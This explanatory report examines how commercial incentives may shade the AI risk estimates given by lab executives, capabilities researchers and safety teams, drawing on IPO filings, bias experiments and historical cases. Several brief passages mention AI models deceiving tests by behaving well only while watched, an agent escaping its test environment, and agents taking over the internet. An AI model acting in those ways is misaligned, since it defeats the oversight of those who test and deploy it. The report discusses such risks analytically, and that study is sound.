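# How Commercial Incentives Shape the Risk Statements of AI Lab Executives, Researchers and Safety Teams

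## Who speaks about risk inside an AI lab, and what counts as distortion

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Many of their executives and employees say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely that is. In this report, a risk statement is any claim by a person or company about how likely or how severe harm from AI is, whether it is a percentage given on stage or a line in a legal filing.

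Everyone who makes a risk statement from inside an AI lab has a stake in it. Executives have shares to sell and regulators to reassure, though they may also gain when their product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous. Capabilities researchers make models more powerful, so a slowdown would hurt their work and their shares, and a high risk estimate is an argument for a slowdown. Safety teams, who study, test for or reduce harm from the models, may get more staff and influence when colleagues take the danger seriously. So the three groups may have reasons to shade the same estimate in different directions. It is hard to establish which group shades it most, because nobody knows the true risk.

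### Three groups and their interests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the easiest company to examine because it had to disclose its pay and control structure before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The disclosure is in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

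Executives are the founders and top managers who speak for the company to investors, governments and the public. At Anthropic, most of their target pay is equity that vests over time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the company wants this to tie their incentives to long-term shareholder value. Chief executive Dario Amodei received a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and about $13.3 million in stock and options. The founders' existing stakes are far larger, at roughly 240 million shares each, or about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders have promised to give most of the money away, which weakens the motive of personal enrichment but not the desire for the company to win.

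Anthropic's executives formally answer to several parties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote. Public shareholders cannot outvote either body, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes, so the chief executive has little reason to fear a shareholder revolt. The company still depends on investors and customers for money because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held $131.8 billion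 in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Capabilities researchers answer to those executives, and the company's revenue depends on what they produce. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The researchers' pay rises with the share price. Outstanding stock options at Anthropic had a paper value of $98.2 billion in June 2026 and an average exercise price of $2.89 a share, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Eligible staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's annual results. The stakes surely vary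 widely among employees, though Anthropic does not publish who holds what. Headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five employees joined after the early years, when shares were cheapest.

Members of the safety team hold the same kind of equity, so they are less of a counterweight than their job titles suggest. A rise in the share price benefits an alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend) just as it benefits the person who trained the model. Safety staff differ in their work and their internal budget. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude, for example to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. These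 staff compete for resources with the people whose models they test. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026, and Reuters notes that the company's prospectus describes limited funds that must cover computing power, expensive talent and safety.

Some of the most prominent speakers fit two groups. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, does safety research, reverse-engineering neural networks so that people can understand them, and he holds 242.9 million shares. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* gives almost the same holding for Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who helped devise Anthropic's method of training models against a set of written principles. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* gives a first-hand account of a 2023 alignment team meeting, led by Kaplan, at which Evan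 Hubinger presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive model and try to remove the deception. Hubinger now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Paul Christiano, once OpenAI's head of alignment, joined its board and the board's safety committee in September 2026. The least bad rule is to sort people by the job they held when they spoke, though for someone like Olah that label hides a shareholding worth many times a salary.

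### Where risk statements appear

The form of a statement usually reveals which group stands behind it.

| Kind of statement | Who usually makes it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in an interview | Executives, and lately safety leads | Press and public |
| Open letter | Executives and researchers together | Governments and public |
| System card rating | Safety team, in the company's name | Customers, regulators, other researchers |
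| Prospectus line | Executives and outside lawyers | Investors and the SEC |
| Testimony | Executives | Legislators |
| Resignation post | Departing researchers | Public and former colleagues |

Amodei gave the best-known interview figure in 2025, when he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Open letters spread responsibility over many signatories and tend to settle on wording that all of them can accept. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many academics, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Witnesses also have reason to be cautious, since a false answer to a legislature has consequences.

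A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and safety judgments. It rates risk in words such as "low", and the ratings apply to a particular model or the company's present situation. In its broader risk assessment of August 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low, but added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

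The prospectus line is the most heavily lawyered of the six. Anthropic wrote there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 of the filing's 335 pages on risk factors, against 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The length is weak evidence of alarm, because companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Outside law firms also do much of the drafting. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini for Anthropic, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI. The commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears only briefly and that the company is "downplaying the danger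 quite a lot".

Researchers also speak about risk in resignation posts, which became prominent in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left and accused both of recklessness. Serving colleagues replied to him under their own names. Independent en Español's *Un empleado de Anthropic ve un 10% de probabilidad* reports that one of them, Samuel Marks, said his reply was personal and not on behalf of Anthropic. Percentage estimates of risk appear in interviews and personal posts, while prospectuses and system cards mostly describe risk in words. Any comparison of numbers between roles therefore relies on a small and informal part of the record.

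### What p(doom) measures

Those percentages are usually called p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected examples ranging from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The estimates are also hard to compare because they often refer to different events.

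Risk estimates can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Amodei's 25% covers much more. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes it as including societal destabilisation, severe misuse and existential threats, so one person could hold both views without contradiction. Christiano's estimates also vary widely with the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists him at 46%. That number comes from a 2023 post in which he gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% probability that most humans die in that period.

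The most common confusion, even among specialists, is between extinction and "existential risk", a wider term that includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of humanity's potential. *Low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this confusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord as estimating a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, about ten percentage points of it from AI, but Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) was for existential catastrophe in the wider sense. People also disagree about how to classify permanent loss of control. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom.

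The period an estimate covers matters nearly as much. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Hubinger's 10% covers a single decade. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade until 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. He probably does not think the risk is spread so evenly, since he worries about the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might happen once and early. The calculation only shows how misleading it is to compare a ten-year figure directly with a seventy-four-year one.

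Hubinger's worry is also compatible with his view, shared by his employer, that current models pose low risk, because his 10% estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet. A reassuring system card and an alarming post therefore do not by themselves show that anyone has distorted a risk estimate.

Last, an estimate may be conditional. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this decade, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if built. Ignoring other routes to disaster,

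p(doom) = p(built) × p(doom if built) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

That person can honestly say either 10% or 20%. Christiano's September 2026 warning is conditional. He expects permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Survey wording can also add a condition, less visibly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers but added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The median answer from an audience at Harvard was around 50%, against 5% in the original survey. The paper lists several other possible causes, chiefly that the audience was self-selected, so the effect of the added wording remains unknown.

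### Three yardsticks

Because we can't measure the true risk, anyone who claims that an estimate is distorted has to compare it with some other benchmark. An estimate is inflated if the speaker's interests have pushed it above that benchmark, and deflated if they have pushed it below. Three benchmarks are available, and each has a serious flaw.

The most direct yardstick for distortion is the speaker's private estimate, meaning the probability they would give if they had nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. If he is right, their public numbers are lower than their private ones. His claim is hearsay, he had just quit, and he named nobody, but he was in a position to hear such conversations. Anonymous surveys are the usual substitute for overhearing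 people, but respondents may still feel pressure to give a respectable answer. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one respondent to an earlier survey recalls feeling uneasy about answering 65% where he expected reputable peers to answer 10%, even though he believed the survey was anonymous. He gave his real figure anyway. A more serious problem with this yardstick is that it detects only people who knowingly shade their answers, and misses those who have sincerely come to believe what suits them.

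To identify those people, one needs estimates from similar people who don't have the same interest. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Hubinger's event, extinction within ten years, is included in the survey's broader outcome, so to be consistent he would have to answer the survey question with at least his 10%, which is above the median. This doesn't show that interest raised his estimate, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take alignment jobs, and the comparison group may know less about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a survey of AI experts, finds that many of them have had limited exposure to core safety concepts.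 Clean comparison groups are also scarce. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags forecasters who build or fund the systems in question, but it warns that conditions, horizons and definitions differ between estimates.

The same statement can be too low by one of these measures and too high by the other. If an executive puts the risk at 10% on television but believes it is 20%, and disinterested colleagues in the field say 5%, the public figure is half the executive's own estimate and double the colleagues' estimate.

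The third test of distortion is to compare statements with outcomes, where events allow it. Some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overhyping AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He told CBS News that "some of the things just can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future. In the same interview he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and in September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. By the autumn of 2027 researchers should have a fair idea of whether that second capability exists, though its absence would not strictly prove him wrong, because he said "could". A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Someone who assigns 10% to each of twenty separate events should see about two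 of them happen, and only a record of that length would show consistent overstatement or understatement. No such record can exist for extinction, so this test works only on the nearer and smaller claims that the same people make.

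## How a personal interest bends a risk estimate

An executive who publicly puts the risk at 5% may privately believe it is 10%. She may also sincerely believe 5%, after years of hearing mostly the case for it. Or she may have believed 5% before she joined the company, and taken the job partly for that reason. The audience hears the same number in all three cases, but her interests affect it differently in each, so evidence that reveals one effect can miss the others.

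Strategic reporting means knowingly stating an estimate that differs from one's private estimate for personal gain. Where it is common, people's private and public statements should differ, and their public estimates should vary with the audience, so that investors hear lower figures than those given in anonymous surveys. Coxon's complaint about how senior colleagues talk to the press is a complaint about strategic reporting.

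Motivated reasoning means sincerely coming to believe what suits one's interests. People who reason this way say the same things in private as in public, so the sign to look for is that their beliefs change with their jobs. If two people start from the same evidence and take jobs with opposing interests, their risk estimates should diverge, and someone who moves from testing models to selling them should become less worried. But a job also gives people information. Safety staff see test results that salespeople don't, so if their risk estimates rise after a year of reading those results, they may simply have learned from them. Establishing motivated reasoning would require showing that a colleague with the same access and no stake would have changed their estimate less.

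A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or speaks, not from anyone changing their view. Suppose that half of 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other half at 20%, and that a safety team hires 40 of the more worried half and 10 of the rest. The team's average estimate is then 17%, and the average among the remaining 50 is 8%. Nobody has changed their mind or misreported their private estimate, but the team's average is above the 12.5% average of all 100 researchers and the other group's is below it. Selection can also affect which estimates the public hears. If a press office always sends the calmest of ten scientists to interviews, the public hears a low estimate even though none of the ten has changed theirs.

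### A small model of the shaded estimate

The simple algebraic model below shows how strategic reporting works and why outsiders find it hard to detect. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real person's behavior.

A speaker privately puts the risk at p, in percentage points, and chooses a figure r to state. Each point on the stated figure is worth b to the speaker. For an executive who is selling shares, b may be negative, because alarm costs money. For a team that is asking for more staff, b may be positive. Straying from the private estimate has a cost of k(r − p)², where k measures how much the speaker stands to lose in credibility, legal trouble or conscience. The square means that a little rounding costs almost nothing while a large gap costs a lot. The speaker picks the r that makes

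b·r − k(r − p)²

as large as possible. The slope of that expression is b − 2k(r − p), and setting it to zero gives

r = p + b/(2k).

So the speaker shifts the estimate by b/(2k) points. The shift grows with the benefit from the statement and shrinks as the penalty for departing from the private estimate rises. The results below are for speakers who all privately believe the risk is 10%.

| Speaker | b | k | Stated estimate |
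|---|---|---|---|
| Loses from alarm | −2 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Gains from alarm | +1 | 0.25 | 12% |
| Loses from alarm, high cost of straying | −2 | 1 | 9% |
| Gains from alarm, high cost of straying | +1 | 1 | 10.5% |
| Addresses both audiences at once | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.25 | 8% |

The executive in the top row gets a payoff of −20 if she states her honest estimate of 10%. Stating 6% gives −16, because she gains 8 from causing less alarm and loses 4 for departing from her estimate. Stating 5% or 7% gives −16.25, so 6% is her best choice. If k rises to 1, as it might in a document where a misstatement can bring a lawsuit, she says 9%.

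The last row describes someone whose interview reaches both investors, who dislike alarm, and lawmakers, who may take a worried company more seriously. The two interests partly cancel, and the speaker says 8%. If they had cancelled completely, the speaker would have said 10%, the honest answer, despite having strong interests on both sides. An accurate statement therefore doesn't prove that the speaker is disinterested. For the same reason, a speaker with only one audience, such as a manager pitching to her own board, may shade her estimate more than one who addresses everyone at once.

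The 6% and 12% in this table come from people who agree completely, but two honest people who privately believed 6% and 12% would report the same numbers. An outsider sees only r, and one observation isn't enough to work out both p and b/(2k). Knowing a speaker's job may reveal the sign of b, and so the likely direction of the shading, but not its size. People often discount an estimate because of who gave it ("he would say that"), but this assumes a value for b/(2k) that nobody has measured.

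Comparing the same person's statements when b or k changes but the evidence does not can help detect shading. If an executive says 6% in interviews and 9% under oath, she was shading her estimate in the interviews. If she sincerely believed 6%, she would say 6% both times. But this test only works on strategic reporting. Suppose her interests had already pulled her sincere belief from 10% down to 7%. She would then say 3% in the interview and 6% when k rises to 1. No penalty for lying, however large, would get her above 7%, because a penalty only pushes her toward reporting what she believes.

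The model is crude, partly because it shades every private estimate by the same number of points. A speaker who believed 3% and had the top row's incentives would want to say −1%. In practice she would say "very low" or say nothing, and silence is a form of shading that doesn't appear in any collection of quoted percentages.

### Experiments on sincere bias

Psychologists and economists have tested how a personal interest changes people's estimates by randomly assigning them roles in experiments on lawsuits and company valuations. Random assignment means that people's existing views don't determine which role they take, and rewarding accuracy removes most of the reason to misstate an estimate deliberately. AI researchers can't be randomly assigned to jobs in the same way.

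In the best-known design, from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. Some people learned their role before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their predictions.

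The gap between the two sides' predictions was smaller when people learned their role after reading, and those pairs also settled more often. Plaintiffs and defendants did not differ in temperament or information, so the role must have affected how people read the evidence. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, in 1993 with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, when the award itself was $30,560. It adds that an expert in civil litigation, rather than a judge, had set that figure, and that the experimenters were interested only in the distance between the two sides, not in which side came closer. Comparisons between roles inside an AI lab have the same limit, because a gap between the safety team and the executives could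 come from either group alone or from both.

This evidence suggests that someone who first studies AI risk as an employee, with shares and a team, is more exposed to this bias than someone who formed a view before taking the job. The first resembles the people who knew their side from the start, and the second resembles those who read the file before learning their side.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which is generous, partly because people's weighting of the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole difference in settlement.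 The effect on settlement looks like the weakest part of the 1995 result, while several other experiments have also found bias in the predictions themselves.

Two studies address the objection that advocates may favour their side because they chose it. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?*, used moot court competitions at three US law schools, where organisers assign students to a side at random. On average, each side still thought the merits favoured it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention*, found a substantial bias within 40 minutes of students learning which side they represented. Reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy did not reduce the bias.

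Paying people for accuracy does little to remove the bias they acquire from a role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) offered students who had played prosecutor or defence counsel 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling. The students still favoured their side after the role had ended. If the same holds in AI labs, a researcher's risk estimate in the weeks after resigning may still be influenced by the job, or by any dispute that led them to leave.

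One intervention has reduced the bias, at least among students. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students and asked half of them to write down the weaknesses of their own side before predicting the award. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 in pairs who made no list and $4,676, not statistically different from zero, in pairs who did. The share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. In earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The same pattern is common in the debate over AI risk, where each camp attributes the other's estimates to self-interest.

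Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise on 468 law students who played the lawyers. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what a fair settlement would be. Bias also varied among students in the same role, and was stronger in those who scored high on a need for definite answers. Stark and Milyavsky note that the technique failed when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases, possibly because lawyers care more about real cases. AI employees have far more invested than students do, so the good result from the MBA class may not transfer to them.

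*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) comes closest to the situation inside a company. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it fell within $3 million of $14 million, the figure that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on. In the terms of the model, b was gone and some k remained, so the private figures should have been honest. Sellers' agents still averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, so they seem to have believed their own advice.

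The experiment also varied how agents earned their fee. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gain, and some hoped for further business at the client's discretion. The type of pay changed how agents responded to their clients' public valuations but did not significantly change what they privately thought the company was worth. In a follow-up in which every agent received the flat fee, working for one side still produced the gap ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and getting to know the client beforehand did not widen it.

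People also had little idea how far their estimates had moved. The buyers' agents in the first of these experiments thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the follow-up, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the expert figure, but only 25% were. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had earlier called this process moral seduction and used it to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

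Professionals are somewhat less biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but two conditions should have suppressed it. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

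For AI labs, the most useful finding is that loyalty changed private beliefs and pay did not. This suggests that a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher who hold the same shares would still see the risk differently, since each is loyal to a different team, and that equity may matter less than critics assume. The evidence on equity is weak, because the laboratory stakes were only a few dollars and can't show how a holding worth millions affects someone's judgment. The experiments also lasted only about an hour. Years in a role might deepen the bias, or might reduce it as evidence and arguments from colleagues accumulate.

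### Past disputes that events later settled

In a few historical disputes outside the laboratory, people in different roles disagreed about a risk that later events made clear. These disputes are famous because someone was badly wrong, so they can't show how often people with a stake mislead others, but they show that a role can greatly change an estimate.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he recorded estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years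 and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was, if anything, slightly optimistic. If each flight had carried the risk the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. With the managers' figure, it would have been roughly one in a million.

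Even with all of the commission's evidence, Feynman did not claim to know why the managers' estimate was so far off. At the end of his appendix, which the blog Laboratorium (2003) reprints, he gives two possible explanations. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's reliability and keep the money coming, or they may have "sincerely believed" their number, in which case they had hardly been talking to their own engineers. The first would be strategic reporting, and the second would be motivated reasoning or plain ignorance.

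NASA's managers, who played down the shuttle's risk, are only a loose precedent for AI executives, who often give high risk figures, such as Amodei's 25%. Technical staff at AI labs also usually own equity in their employer, which the shuttle's engineers did not. NASA's engineers could work out a failure rate from rockets and engine parts that had failed before. No lab has a failure rate for superintelligence, so its technical staff can't ground an estimate in the same way. Their direct experience with AI systems is still of some use on narrower questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

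Exxon is a clearer case of a company whose public statements differed from its own specialists' conclusions. Internal memos that journalists uncovered in 2015 showed that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause warming with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) starts from these memos and compares the company's temperature projections with what happened. In a conference abstract on the same work, Rahmstorf and colleagues report that most of the projections matched later warming and were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and predicted about when human-caused warming would become detectable.

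The company's public statements contradicted its own projections. In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a statement from Rahmstorf's institute, PIK, Supran said the company exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models, played up global cooling and feigned ignorance about when warming would be measurable. Supran is a committed critic of ExxonMobil, and he called the findings the "nail-in-the-coffin" of its defence that others had falsely accused it. But the projections can be checked against the temperature record, which doesn't depend on his opinion of the company.

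The Exxon documents can't show how the interest influenced any one person. The scientists' estimates seem to have stayed sound. The people who wrote the public statements may have known better, or may have persuaded themselves that the models were shaky. The company also chose who spoke for it, and a firm can mislead the public this way even while most of its staff hold honest views. AI lab staff speak more freely, through personal posts and system cards. But outsiders could compare Exxon's private and public positions only after decades, once the memos came out and the climate had warmed. Nobody outside the labs has a comparable archive yet, and even with one, no outcome could confirm the private p(doom) figures in it.

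In both of those cases, people made a danger look smaller. The best-known example of people making one look larger is Team B, a panel of outside experts that George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, brought in during 1976 to reassess Soviet strategic forces. The agency's critics argued that it had been underestimating Soviet missile deployments for years, which was partly true of the 1960s. Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, worked from the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts and reached a much more alarming conclusion about Soviet aims and capabilities.

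Team B thought that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. The panel sometimes treated missing evidence as ominous. Analysts had found no sign that the Soviet Union had a working way to detect American submarines without sound, but Team B raised the possibility that it had already deployed one unnoticed. Defenders reply that the exercise was meant to challenge a complacent consensus, and that Team B judged Soviet military doctrine more accurately than it estimated weapons numbers. Historians still disagree about the doctrine.

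Team B's estimate owed much to how its members were chosen. The organisers deliberately picked people known for a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held, as the panel's own report acknowledged. The members' task also pushed them towards alarm, since a panel convened to find out whether the CIA had been too relaxed has little to report if it had not. A corporate safety team is similar in that worried people tend to apply, but unlike Team B, it also has to approve its employer's products and work alongside the people who build them.

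AI safety has a problem similar to the submarine argument. A model that passes its tests may be safe, or it may have learned to behave well while people are watching. The worry isn't foolish, but a researcher who treats both failed and passed tests as grounds for alarm can only raise their estimate of the risk. Unlike Team B, AI researchers can check their tests by planting the danger themselves. Hubinger proposed an experiment of this kind with deceptive models in 2023. If the safety team's tests reliably catch a deception that colleagues have planted, a clean result on the next model should lower the estimate, at least for similar deceptions. If the tests miss it, a clean result should reassure nobody, including the executives who want to announce it.

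## Executives: pressure from investors, regulators and recruits

Investors, customers, lawmakers, job applicants and competitors all hear what an AI executive says about danger, and they don't all want to hear the same thing. In terms of the model above, each audience contributes its own b, and the speaker responds to the total, which probably shifts with the news.

### What each audience rewards

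Investors like a dangerous product when the danger comes from its capability. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for slower development across the industry. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day the company reported 3.1 workdays of labour by its AI agents for every human workday. An investor who saw both statements would learn that the technology is alarming and that OpenAI uses it extensively.

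Investors dislike danger when it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or a decision to build less. Chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both called for a slower pace, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). Critics who treat warnings as marketing usually mean claims that the product is frighteningly capable. They less often consider calls for the company to hold back its next model, which would cost shareholders money. The September warnings evidently didn't scare investors away from OpenAI. Reuters, relaying Bloomberg, reported at the end of the month that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Its revenue was also growing fast, so the valuation doesn't show that the warnings helped.

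Customers mostly want reassurance. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from corporate clients, its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 (reported in UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). For a bank or a hospital, an agent that breaks out of its test environment is a defective product, so executives have a reason to place the danger in future models and speak calmly about the one on sale. In the interview in which he discussed the risk of extinction, Altman also said that OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was not an existential threat (Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). He may well be right, but his statement is weak evidence because a chief executive selling the model would have said the same if it were dangerous.

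Regulation gives executives reasons both to warn about risks and to keep quiet about them. Warnings encourage rules, which cost money to follow, but an established company may prefer rules that it helped to write. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for binding federal rules, and critics close to the White House replied that the big labs wanted to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* also reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and to leave freely downloadable models alone. This weakens the criticism, because such rules would burden OpenAI and spare most of its smaller rivals. The critics could still argue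 that expensive testing would discourage other companies from trying to build the most powerful models. OpenAI would also gain if one federal law spared it from complying with many different state laws.

Executives who want to hire safety-minded researchers have a reason to sound alarmed about AI. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The announcement warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs. A candidate who fears the technology will want managers who fear it too, and an executive who dismissed the danger would lose such people to a competitor. Current staff apply similar pressure. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman told employees in early September 2026 that OpenAI was considering slowing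 its most advanced work, days before he discussed it with the press. Recruits who mainly want to build powerful models may create the opposite pressure.

Competition gives executives a reason to emphasise the risks that other companies pose. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 14 September Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. He has an obvious commercial reason to worry about the second if the dominant company is not OpenAI. He also said he got nervous about rumours that some people considered alignment sufficiently solved because their model was "a nice guy". He didn't name them, but he almost certainly meant people outside OpenAI. Competition also makes a shared slowdown easier to support in public than a unilateral one,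 because a shared slowdown holds back rivals too.

### What a misstatement costs in law

The law penalises false or misleading risk statements most heavily in the registration statement for a share offering. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if that document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an innocent error. The officers who sign, the directors and the underwriting banks are liable too, unless they can prove that they took reasonable care.

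If Anthropic's prospectus contained such an error and the shares, which it sold at $83, had fallen to $50 when an investor sued, the investor could claim up to $33 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants could trace to other causes. Someone who bought at a higher price on the open market would still be limited to $33 a share and would also have to show that the shares came from the offering itself, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023).

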